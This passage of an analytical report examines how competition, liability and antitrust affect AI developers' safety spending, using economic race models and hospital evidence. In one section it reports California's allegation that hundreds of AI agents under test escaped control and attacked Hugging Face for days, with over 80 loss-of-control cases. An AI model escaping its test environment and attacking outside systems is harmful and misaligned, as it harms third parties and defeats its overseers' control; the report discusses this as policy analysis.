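| Sells the check only to hospitals, at $120, and the plain version to shops at $100 | 600 × $70 + 400 × $60 = $66,000 |

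If the monopolist sells only one version, it leaves the check out. Selling a second version with the check solves the problem in this example, but some safety comes from how the developer trains the model and is hard to sell separately.

A monopolist may also err in the other direction and make its chatbot more cautious than most of its users would like, if its marginal customers are nervous people who have barely started using AI. A regulator cannot infer the other users' preferences from prices, so it would need another source, such as surveys, to correct the level of safety.

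Competition changes which customers are marginal, because each developer must also consider customers who might leave for a rival. If hospitals compare models carefully and switch quickly, competition gives developers more reason to invest in the leak check. But if hospitals need a year to change models and hobbyists can switch in a minute, developers may compete for the hobbyists instead. The evidence on switching that an authority collects to define a market could therefore also show which customers' safety preferences developers have most reason to satisfy.

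Evidence from cable television suggests that rivals can push quality up a long way. *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets* (Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum, 2019) estimated that between 1997 and 2006, the quality of US cable packages was 23% to 55% above the best level for society and prices were 33% to 74% too high. The paper measured quality by the number of channels, giving more weight to expensive ones, and attributed the excess quality to competition from satellite companies that offered larger packages. Without those rivals, cable packages would have been below the best level. A developer with an unusually safe model might push its competitors to improve safety in the same way, but customers can count channels much more easily than they can judge a model's safety.

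Theory about digital products suggests the opposite. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models a seller that pays once to create the best version of a product and can then copy it, or sell worse versions, at no extra cost. A monopolist invests too little in the best version because it earns the extra revenue only from customers who buy that version. Competition makes the underinvestment worse. When two firms' products are similar in quality, price competition drives the price of the second-best one to zero, and the leader can charge only for the difference in quality. If customers would pay $10 for a rival's level of safety and $12 for the leader's, the leader can charge only $2.

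In this model, more customers get the best version of the product under competition than under monopoly. Banning worse versions also gets the best one to more customers, but it further reduces the monopolist's investment. A rule requiring identical safeguards in free and paid chatbots could have both effects.

The model is a better fit for a training method that a developer pays for once than for a filter that uses compute in every conversation. Neither paper studied safety, and together they give no general reason to expect visible safety to rise or fall with the number of competitors.

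### Safety that customers cannot see

When customers can't judge safety before they buy, a developer can promise it and save money by not providing it. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) argues that when no court can enforce such a promise and managers care only about money, a firm will keep it only if it expects to lose more in future profit than it gains by cheating once.

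Suppose a developer can save $100 million by skipping security work, and there is a 50% chance that customers will find out and leave for good. Let *G* be the saving, *d* the chance of discovery, *r* the yearly discount rate and *π* the yearly profit at risk. A profit of *π* every year is worth *π/r* today, so honesty pays if

*dπ/r* ≥ *G*, or *π* ≥ *rG/d*

At a discount rate of 10%, the developer must have at least $20 million of annual profit at risk (0.10 × $100 million / 0.5).

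| Situation | Chance of discovery | Discount rate | Yearly profit at risk needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case above | 50% | 10% | $20 million |
| Independent auditors inspect the work | 90% | 10% | $11 million |
| Customers rarely learn of leaks | 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| Managers care mostly about the next few years | 50% | 30% | $60 million |

Under perfect competition the price just covers the cost of honest production, so firms have no future profit to lose by cheating, and every firm cheats. Customers expect this and pay only for the quality they can check, so nobody supplies the better product. Klein and Leffler reach this result even though they assume that all customers hear about any cheating before their next purchase. If customers find out more slowly, the price must be higher still to keep firms honest.

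Firms can have reason to provide hidden safety without a monopoly. In Klein and Leffler's theory, new firms can enter the market, and competition may lead firms to spend the extra revenue on advertising or other assets that would lose their value if customers left. A firm's incentive to stay honest comes from the margin between its revenue and the costs it could recover by closing. A developer that has already paid for training may have a large margin of this kind even while making an overall loss, at least until it has to pay for the next model.

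An authority could therefore mistake a high price that supports trust for a sign of market power. If a developer charges 20% more than its rivals, customers may be paying for a reputation that it would lose by cheating, or they may have no good alternative. The authority could check whether customers left after a scandal, because a firm whose customers stay has little reason to protect its reputation.

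A monopolist may earn large profits but risk little of them by cheating on safety. Suppose one earns $100 million a year and would lose only 10% of its customers after a scandal, because the rest couldn't do without the product. It risks only about $10 million, so cheating is profitable if it saves more than that. A developer that earns $30 million in a market with good alternatives might lose all of it, so it has a stronger reason to stay honest. Safety that customers can't observe is likely to be best protected when developers earn healthy margins and customers can still leave.

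In a complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe and played down its dangerous errors. If the allegations are true, the fear of losing customers was not enough to keep OpenAI honest, perhaps because users had little chance of discovering the problems.

### Harm to the industry's reputation

Customers and politicians do not always distinguish between developers. If one company's agent deletes a hospital's records, legislators might ban every company's agents. Klein and Leffler note in passing that when customers can't tell which firm made a bad product, all firms in the industry lose sales. Each firm then bears only part of the damage it causes.

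Suppose that safety work by one developer would prevent an expected loss of $60 million to the industry and $200 million to outsiders. Without that work, a monopolist would bear the whole $60 million, while one of four equal firms would bear $15 million.

| Cost of the work | Does a monopolist pay? | Does one of four equal firms pay? | Net effect on society if someone pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
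| $10 million | Yes | Yes | Gains $250 million |
| $20 million | Yes | No | Gains $240 million |
| $100 million | No | No | Gains $160 million |
| $300 million | No | No | Loses $40 million |

The four firms could share the $20 million cost and each gain a net $10 million, but they would need an agreement, which antitrust law might restrict. A large firm might also pay alone. A firm with 40% of the industry would bear $24 million of the $60 million loss, so it would have reason to spend the $20 million even though its smaller rivals would benefit without contributing.

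A developer's incentive to invest in safety depends on its share of the loss it could prevent, which can differ from its share of the market a court defines. A company with 60% of frontier sales and 20% of all AI sales would bear most of the damage if the public turned against frontier models, but a much smaller share if the public turned against AI in general. Both sales figures would stay the same if a judge redefined the market.

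*Market concentration implications of foundation models* argues that concentration may make developers take accidents and misuse more seriously. The example supports this, but only for the $60 million that the industry loses.

Competition can strengthen a developer's incentive to invest in safety when everyone knows which company was responsible for an accident. If the developer expected to lose $30 million from customers leaving for rivals, on top of $15 million in other losses, its total loss would be $45 million and it would pay for the $20 million of safety work. A monopolist's customers would have no rival to go to. With more competitors, a developer has less reason to protect the reputation they all share, but it can have more reason to protect its own.

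### Harm to outsiders, and liability

Neither a monopolist nor a competing firm has a direct commercial reason to prevent harm to outsiders. Customers might pay a little to protect outsiders, but each could leave that expense to the others. A monopolist could cause less harm by charging more and selling less, but that does not help if the danger comes from testing a model before anyone buys it.

Liability law can make a developer pay for the harm it causes outsiders. In the example above, a developer that had to compensate outsiders in full would save $200 million by doing the safety work, plus its share of the industry's loss. The total is $260 million for the monopolist and $215 million for one of the four firms. Both would spend even $100 million on the work, so the number of competitors would hardly affect the decision.

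Liability works only if the developer can afford the damages. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. A power company with $100 million in assets might likewise spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

The effect also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the $200 million in the example comes from a disaster that would cost outsiders $20 billion. Suppose also that the law requires exactly $20 million of safety work, which lowers the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. The table leaves out any loss of reputation.

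| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Is the $20 million worth spending? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Under neither rule |
| $1.5 billion | $15 million | $30 million | Only under negligence |
| $5 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Under both |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Under both |

A negligence rule gives developers a stronger incentive to invest in safety than strict liability does, because a careful developer escapes liability, while under strict liability safety work only halves its chance of having to pay. But under negligence a court has to decide how much care is enough, which is difficult when models and safety methods change every few months. Careful developers also don't pay for the harm their models still cause, so they may build models whose risks outweigh their benefits.

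Market structure matters again when a developer's assets are limited. If a developer with $6 billion became four companies with $1.5 billion each, the saving under strict liability would fall from $60 million to $15 million per company, and none of the four would spend the $20 million. Strong price competition could have a similar effect over time by reducing the profits that developers accumulate. The largest AI developers, which investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, could pay for most accidents. But a catastrophe might destroy much of that value before the victims could collect.

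Insurance could cover what a developer can't pay, but the developers most likely to run out of money have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of coverage spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. An insurer could check fairly easily whether a developer had hired outside testers, but would find it harder to judge whether the testing was thorough.

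A government could instead allow only developers with enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause to enter the market. Shavell warns that such a rule can shut out firms whose work would have been worthwhile. In AI, it would also create a new barrier to entry and might leave fewer competitors for an antitrust authority to protect.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to hold a developer liable for harm to outsiders. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that Nvidia later agreed to buy. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed. Hundreds of AI agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about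 two and a half days. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of them until Hugging Face reported the attack.

This harm was external and had hardly any connection to sales. The agents were running in an internal test, and Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its products. Customers therefore had little reason of their own to leave. The state argues that people and organizations that use the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is close to how economists define external harm.

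The suit also concerns aspects of safety that customers can't observe. California alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about its safeguards, and that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 cases during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegation is true, customers who relied on the company's disclosures would have greatly underestimated how often this happened.

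An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. Despite its name, the Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices in general, so the state does not need to define a market or prove market power. OpenAI could be liable however many rivals a court in another case included in ChatGPT's market.

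The penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, far too little to influence a large developer's safety budget. If it counted one violation for each misled user, the total for a million users would be $5 billion.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. That would remove the gain from violations that are caught, but it might not deter a company that expected to escape detection. If a developer saves $100 million and has a 50% chance of being caught, it still gains $50 million on average when the court takes back only the savings.

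A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could affect safety more than either payment. It would apply before the next accident, so its effect would not depend on whether OpenAI could pay for the damage afterward. The court would have to decide which safeguards are adequate and be able to check that OpenAI used them. The order would not bind other developers, but a ruling that unsafe testing is a public nuisance would give them reason to expect similar suits.

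## Arguments that competition lowers or raises safety spending

Competition may lead developers to launch models before testing them properly. But a developer with no rivals may also neglect safety, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Both arguments can apply to the same company, because they concern different kinds of safety work.

### The premises of the race argument

The argument that competition lowers safety spending assumes that safety work takes time or reduces capability, that being ahead brings large rewards, that buyers can't judge safety, and that no rule binds all rivals.

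Some safety work costs a developer little in the end because it also improves the product. A coding agent that doesn't delete files by mistake is safer and easier to sell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety investments are hard to separate from quality improvements, so fierce competition should lead firms to make plenty of them for many types of accident. But it also argues that firms neglect catastrophic risks. The premise that safety work is a net cost to the developer is strongest for tests that look for rare disasters, because they can delay a launch without improving anything that customers notice.

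Being ahead can be profitable for several reasons. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points to switching costs and to feedback loops in customer data and research. But leads in AI have often been short. A short lead is worth less than a permanent one, although developers then have to compete for it again with every release.

Competition's effect on safety spending depends most on the reward for a very small lead, because a developer that skips two weeks of testing gains only two weeks. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts with a simple model in which two players divide equal resources between safety and capabilities. It argues that the race to cut safety in that model results from unrealistic assumptions, and then relaxes some of them. If a slightly better AI system wins a few more customers instead of the whole market,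 developers have much less reason to cut testing.

The premise about buyers holds only for safety that buyers cannot observe. Better information still would not end the race, because even well-informed buyers have little reason to pay to protect people outside the sale.

Some rules bind many rivals at once. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the EU's AI Act raises the minimum standard of safety by requiring developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks and report. If every developer must run the same test, none falls behind by running it. Voluntary promises are weaker. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping a careful project that comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, but the charter doesn't bind other developers.

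The race argument is therefore strongest for expensive pre-launch tests that protect outsiders and that no law requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that competition can make each developer's sensible choice bad for everyone, but adds that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the result.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the race argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

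Three other quantities describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *e* is their enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
- *μ* is the importance of capability. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is large, skill usually matters more than anything a team can gain by cutting safety.

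Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that one of them lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by about *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win. But there was already a 1/*n* chance that it would win, and in that case it has made its own victory more dangerous by *ε*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

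*se/μ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *μ/(en)*

If this exceeds 1, the team chooses complete safety. Adding teams doesn't change what a team gains by cutting safety, but it reduces what the team loses, because each team is less likely to have won. Teams in a larger race therefore take fewer precautions.

The effect of more teams also depends on what they know. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

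| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 1: two teams | Five teams | Chance of disaster, *μ* = 5: two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Adding teams makes disaster less likely only when each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among two.

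In every column, safety is highest when teams don't know about capabilities. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. These values are equal when *s* = *Δ/e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 20%, while a lead of 0.4 allows 80%.

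Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. An antitrust authority might block such a merger. But the recommendation depends on assumptions that may not fit AI companies: each team chooses its safety level once, can't respond to what the others do, and causes no harm unless it wins.

### Whether two rivals are worse than ten

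Changing the assumption about who can cause a disaster reverses the effect of adding rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every firm releases a product, and the least restrained one determines the risk for everybody. Looser restrictions make a firm's product stronger and more likely to win. A single developer would be more careful because it has nobody to beat. Polborn concludes that two competitors are the worst case and that further competitors reduce recklessness.

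The conclusion depends on the size of the prize. Let *N* be the number of firms, *π* the value of winning divided by a firm's loss in a catastrophe, and *α* a measure of how strongly a better product decides the contest. Polborn's condition for a level of restraint to last can be rearranged so that the temptation to loosen it is

*T* = *α*(*N* − 1)*π* / [*N*(*N* + *π*)]

Restraint can last only if loosening restrictions by 1% lowers the chance of survival by at least *T*%. A higher *T* therefore rules out more of the cautious outcomes. The table sets *α* at 1.

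| Firms | *T* if the prize is half the loss | *T* if the prize is ten times the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.513 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 0.533 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.450 |

Having two firms is worst for safety when the prize for winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. If firms care much more about winning than about the catastrophe, perhaps because they expect others to bear most of the harm, five or ten firms are worse than two. With a large enough *α*, all firms drop every restriction even when the prize is tiny.

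The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a firm risks by cutting safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's safety cuts can cause harm only if that team wins, which becomes less likely as more rivals join. In Polborn's model, a firm that becomes the least careful raises the risk for everyone whether or not it wins, and its chance of gaining from the cut falls as more rivals join. The first assumption suits a race in which one system decides everything, while Polborn's suits dangers such as misuse, where one badly protected chatbot may be enough to cause harm.

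*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

Firms race to build AGI when there are more than a critical number of them, even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. Suppose that AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $100 billion, and otherwise brings the winner $120 billion. A firm that could decide alone would not build it, because it would lose $12 billion on average (0.4 × $120 billion − 0.6 × $100 billion). But if rivals will build it anyway, the firm loses $60 billion on average by staying out. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it loses only $50.4 billion on average, assuming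 that its entry doesn't change the risk of disaster. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this may help explain why AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions on it.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up development. It can also make development safer when there are few firms, but it makes development more dangerous when there are more than the critical number. A cloud remedy that gave developers cheaper compute could therefore help or harm safety depending on how many were racing, even apart from the effects in the compute-pricing model.

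More competitors can still raise total safety spending, because the result concerns only how firms divide a fixed total. If three developers each have $10 billion and spend 20% of it on safety, they spend $6 billion together. If three more arrive with the same budget and all six spend 15%, the total rises to $9 billion, but each of the original three spends $500 million less than before. The larger total benefits research that everyone can use, while tests of a particular model depend on its developer's budget.

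### When to launch and when to pause

A developer can also time its launch according to what it hopes to learn from rivals. Choi and his co-authors model two firms that can deploy an AI system now or test it first and deploy later. Deploying early shows whether the system is safe and gives the firm a larger market share. An unsafe system causes great harm, but the firm bears only part of it.

Competition can make two rival firms deploy their AI systems too early. A firm gains the most from deploying first when both systems turn out to be safe, because an unsafe rival would have to withdraw anyway. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, both are safe 64% of the time when their faults are unrelated and 80% of the time when they share the same faults. Developers that build their models in similar ways therefore have more reason to race to deploy.

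Shared faults can also make firms wait too long. If a rival's launch would reveal whether both systems are safe, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk. The paper calls this insufficient entry because the firms' combined profits would be higher if both deployed and learned from the experience. For a given first-mover advantage, firms race to deploy when the risk is lower and wait too long when it is higher. At still higher risk, neither firm deploys early, whether or not they compete.

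Even a monopolist may launch at the wrong time for society, and liability can correct this. In the model, private and social incentives match when the ratio of the harm a firm doesn't pay for to its liability equals the ratio of users' benefit to its profit. Suppose that a launch would bring the firm $100 million and its users $200 million if the system is safe, but would cause $900 million of harm if it isn't. Society should accept up to a 25% chance of harm, and a firm liable for $300 million would use the same limit. Competition can still make two such firms launch too early, because neither wants the other to get ahead.

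*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The paper compares two simple strategies, in which the firms either race or pace themselves. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. In a middle range both strategies are equilibria, and at high risk racing is no longer one.

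Suppose that profits grow 10% a year while both firms race, that safety research moves half as fast, and that racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. Both firms are better off slowing to the pace of safety research if the risk is above 5%. They may still race when the risk is somewhat higher, because each wants to take profits from the other. This calculation counts only the firms' own losses, and they would be more willing to slow down if they also cared about harm to society.

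*Racing to the Precipice* models a one-time race, in which openness about a rival's progress can increase the danger. When firms compete repeatedly, openness can make continued restraint easier, because firms have more reason to cheat if they can hide new capabilities for a while and delay a rival's response. AI developers release models repeatedly, so the case for openness seems stronger for them, at least while no single release decides the whole race.

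This model and the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) both treat the pace of safety research as fixed and outside firms' control. They are therefore more useful for predicting how long a developer will wait than how much it will spend on safety research while it waits.

### The case that competition raises safety

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for future profits, danger imposed on others, and the contest itself. A monopoly would end the contest, but the other two would still give the remaining developer reasons to hurry.

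Competition may raise safety spending because customers can leave a firm whose products seem unsafe, while a monopolist's customers often can't. This is a good reason to expect competition to improve safety that customers value and can eventually observe, but it gives little reason to expect better protection for people who aren't customers.

Under a monopoly, a single failure can also affect every user. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI and each model has a 2% chance of a serious fault. On average, 20 hospitals are affected whether they all use one model or are split equally among five. But the chance that all 1,000 are affected at once is 2% with one model and about 3 in a billion with five, if the models' faults are independent.

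The same five models are worse than a single model if the danger is a fault that helps someone make a weapon, because an attacker needs only one faulty model. The chance that at least one of the five has the fault is 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single model. More suppliers therefore protect against simultaneous breakdowns but can give attackers more opportunities. Even the protection against breakdowns may be small, since Choi and his co-authors note that many AI systems inherit flaws from a few foundation models. Five brands that run on the same model give no more of this protection than one.

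*Market concentration implications of foundation models* warns that market concentration may increase regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. If one company had most of the experts and test data, officials might have to rely on it to learn which tests were possible, and it could recommend tests it already passed. Competing developers could challenge its evidence, which would make capture harder, but they could also lobby together for weaker rules.

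AI developers' requests for regulation are difficult to interpret. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago's news service that developers may support industry-wide regulation because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Both could be right about parts of the same proposal, because a rule that gives developers time to test may also keep new competitors out.

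Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's competition chief, said in September 2026 that competition in AI reduces risk. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that she also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. In her September 17 speech at Fordham's annual conference in New York, according to an extract published by the Commission, Ribera called antitrust enforcement the "first line of defence in keeping markets open and contestable". But she said it could come too late in digital markets, so Europe also needs rules such as the Digital Markets Act. She wants to stop large technology companies from using their past dominance to gain power in AI.

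Ribera's wider concern is political power. In June she said that economic, technological and informational power were increasingly in the same few hands and that AI was speeding this up, according to MLex (2026). laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026) reports that she also defended European regulation as a way to identify problems with AI quickly. Competition can reduce the risk that one company becomes too powerful to regulate. But keeping the market open also lets more developers compete for the lead, so the race argument still applies to her position unless regulation controls how they compete.

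The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, put more emphasis on slowing down. The day before Ribera's speech, she said the EU would bring AI developers together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). The two aims are compatible if developers compete on price and quality under common limits on dangerous development. Competition authorities have done little work on where competition should give way to such limits. Several have published reports on foundation models, but Choi and his co-authors found that none of these reports had systematically examined how competition affects safety.

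### What research on innovation can and cannot show

Economists studied how competition affects innovation long before they studied its effect on AI safety. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer because the invention replaces profits the monopolist already earns. This is called the replacement effect. If a monopolist earns $60 million a year from its current model and would earn $100 million from a better one, it gains $40 million a year by switching. A newcomer that could take the whole market with the better model would gain the full $100 million.

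The replacement effect can make a monopolist more cautious. Suppose launching the better model now carries a 45% chance of a disaster that wipes out all of the firm's profits, and the launch is worth $55 million on average. The newcomer would launch because it has no existing profits to lose, but the monopolist would wait because it would give up the $60 million it already earns. The same effect could also give a monopolist less reason to invent new safety methods, since a safer model brings in little extra revenue if all potential customers already buy from the monopolist.

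Fear of entry can reverse the replacement effect. Suppose the monopolist would earn $100 million if it launched the new model first, but only $20 million if a newcomer did, while the newcomer would earn $50 million by launching first. Being first is then worth $80 million to the monopolist and $50 million to the newcomer. A monopolist can therefore have a stronger reason to rush than a newcomer.

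In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom, Blundell, Griffith and Howitt found that innovation in British industries first rose and then fell as competition increased. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low firms' profit margins were.

The explanation depends on how close the firms are. Suppose a leader earns $100 million, two equally advanced firms earn $40 million each, and a firm that has fallen behind earns nothing. If competition intensifies, the equally advanced firms' profits fall to $10 million each.

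| Firm's position | Gain from innovating under weak competition | Gain under strong competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level with its rival, and would take the lead | $60 million | $90 million |
| Behind, and would draw level | $40 million | $10 million |

Competition makes firms that are level with their rivals try harder to get ahead, but it discourages firms that are already behind. Level firms have little reason to pull ahead when competition is weak, so many industries stay level, and a little more competition makes the firms in them try harder. Under strong competition, firms soon pull ahead, which leaves many industries with a discouraged follower.

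An authority can't use the inverted-U curve between competition and innovation to determine which level of competition is safest. Patent counts can measure how much firms innovate, but not what they left untested. If safety attracts customers, developers might invest the most in it at moderate levels of competition. But if they innovate faster by testing less, safety could be lowest at those levels, and its curve would be U-shaped. Firms' rewards for safety also often exclude the benefit to outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish their model from earlier work on research races because research in their model creates a disaster risk that both firms share.

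### Rivals that the legal market leaves out

An antitrust authority and a developer may count different companies as rivals. The authority asks which products customers would switch to. The developer also watches companies that might soon overtake it, including those that have sold nothing. A laboratory two months from a better model can hurry everyone else even though it has no market share in the authority's figures.

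Concentration measures also don't always show how close the race is. Ten equal firms have an HHI of 1,000 and two have an HHI of 5,000, but in Polborn's model the temptation to loosen restrictions is more than twice as large with two firms as with ten when the prize is half the loss. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the gap between the top two teams, which has no fixed relation to their sales. A developer with 90% of sales and a one-week lead might cut more tests than one with 30% of sales and a one-year lead.

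An authority might leave Chinese models out of a market for US government contracts because the customers can't buy them, even though those models could still influence how quickly American developers work. The Monopoly Problem (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, reports that President Trump appears to oppose restraints on AI development because he fears they would harm the US position against China. The Speaker of the House gave a similar warning, according to AFP's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026).

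RAND modeled countries' choice of how fast to develop AI as a trade-off between the benefits of being first and dangers such as uncontrolled AI, misuse and war. The model suggests that countries' incentives will continue to favor faster development. If so, a merger of all American developers would still leave China as an important rival in the race, while American customers would have fewer suppliers. Including Chinese models in the market definition would lower the American developers' market shares without slowing the race.

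Foreign competition may be a weaker reason to hurry than politicians suggest. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists domestic competition, global competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a slowdown. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so two American developers that are only weeks apart have more immediate reason to fear each other. Both could add a month of testing and probably stay ahead of the Chinese model, unless a Chinese developer has a much better unreleased model.

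## What has been observed of safety under competition

Models of a safety race give opposite results under different assumptions, so evidence from other industries is useful. Economists have measured how safety, or something close to it, changed when firms faced more rivals or earned less profit. The findings depend largely on whether buyers could judge quality and whether sellers could compete on price.

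| Case | Could buyers judge quality? | Could sellers compete on price? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Poorly | Yes | More heart-attack deaths where competition was stronger |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly, from published information | No | Fewer heart-attack deaths where competition was stronger |
| Car emissions tests in New York | Drivers saw the result and wanted a pass | No | More lenient tests where competition was stronger |
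| Corporate credit ratings | Investors could not check accuracy for years | To some extent | Higher and less accurate ratings as competition grew |
| US airlines | Poorly | Only after 1978 | More accidents at less profitable airlines, but no rise after deregulation |
| US banks | Insured depositors had little reason to try | More freely over time | More risk-taking as the value of future profits fell |

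In all of these studies, competition changed for reasons other than an antitrust finding, such as a government reforming its health service or a small rating agency growing. The studies therefore cover only the last step in the chain from a market definition to a safety budget.

### English hospitals under free and fixed prices

England has tried competition between hospitals twice, with opposite results. From 1991, public hospitals sold care to local health authorities, which negotiated over price and had little information about quality. *Competition and quality*, by Propper, Burgess and Gossage, found that between 1991 and 1999 stronger competition was associated with more deaths among heart-attack patients but shorter waiting times. Hospitals under pressure seem to have improved what health authorities could easily measure, such as waiting times, and cut back on aspects of care that the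 authorities couldn't measure.

In 2006 the government tried again with different rules. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, and a new booking system showed them waiting times. A website later added death and infection rates. The government also set the price of almost every treatment, so hospitals could attract patients only by offering something better. In theory, if the fixed price exceeds the cost of treating one more patient, hospitals will keep improving quality to win patients until the extra profit is gone.

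In *Death by Market Power* (2011), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. They calculated each hospital's HHI from which hospitals people in the surrounding neighborhoods used. An excellent hospital can look like a monopoly because everyone goes there, so they replaced patients' actual choices with those predicted from factors such as distance.

In 2003, heart-attack patients were more likely to die in areas with more hospital competition, but by 2007 they were less likely to. After allowing for differences in patients and staff, Gaynor and his co-authors found that a 10% higher HHI was associated with a 2.46% higher death rate. That would raise the average share of heart-attack patients aged 55 or over who died in the hospital within 28 days from 13.2% to about 13.5%. The American Economic Association's summary of the published version, *When hospitals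 compete, do patients win?* (2016), reports that survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least. Spending did not rise detectably.

Ambulances in England take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so these patients did not choose their hospital. Hospitals were competing for people who could plan their treatment, but emergency patients seem to have benefited too. Similarly, a developer that improved all its testing to win cautious business customers might also protect people who use its free chatbot. But the hospitals still treated the emergency patients, so the result is weak evidence about people who don't use a company's product at all.

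The study is limited because the government changed several things at once, including giving well-run hospitals more control over their money. Comparing areas removes the effect of changes that reached every hospital equally, but not of changes that happened to be larger where competition was stronger. Most US research on hospitals with fixed prices also finds that competition improves quality, although Gaynor and his co-authors cite a Los Angeles study that found higher death rates in less concentrated markets. In a review for the medical journal BMJ, Bevan and Skellern questioned whether the English evidence justified the government's plans to extend competition.

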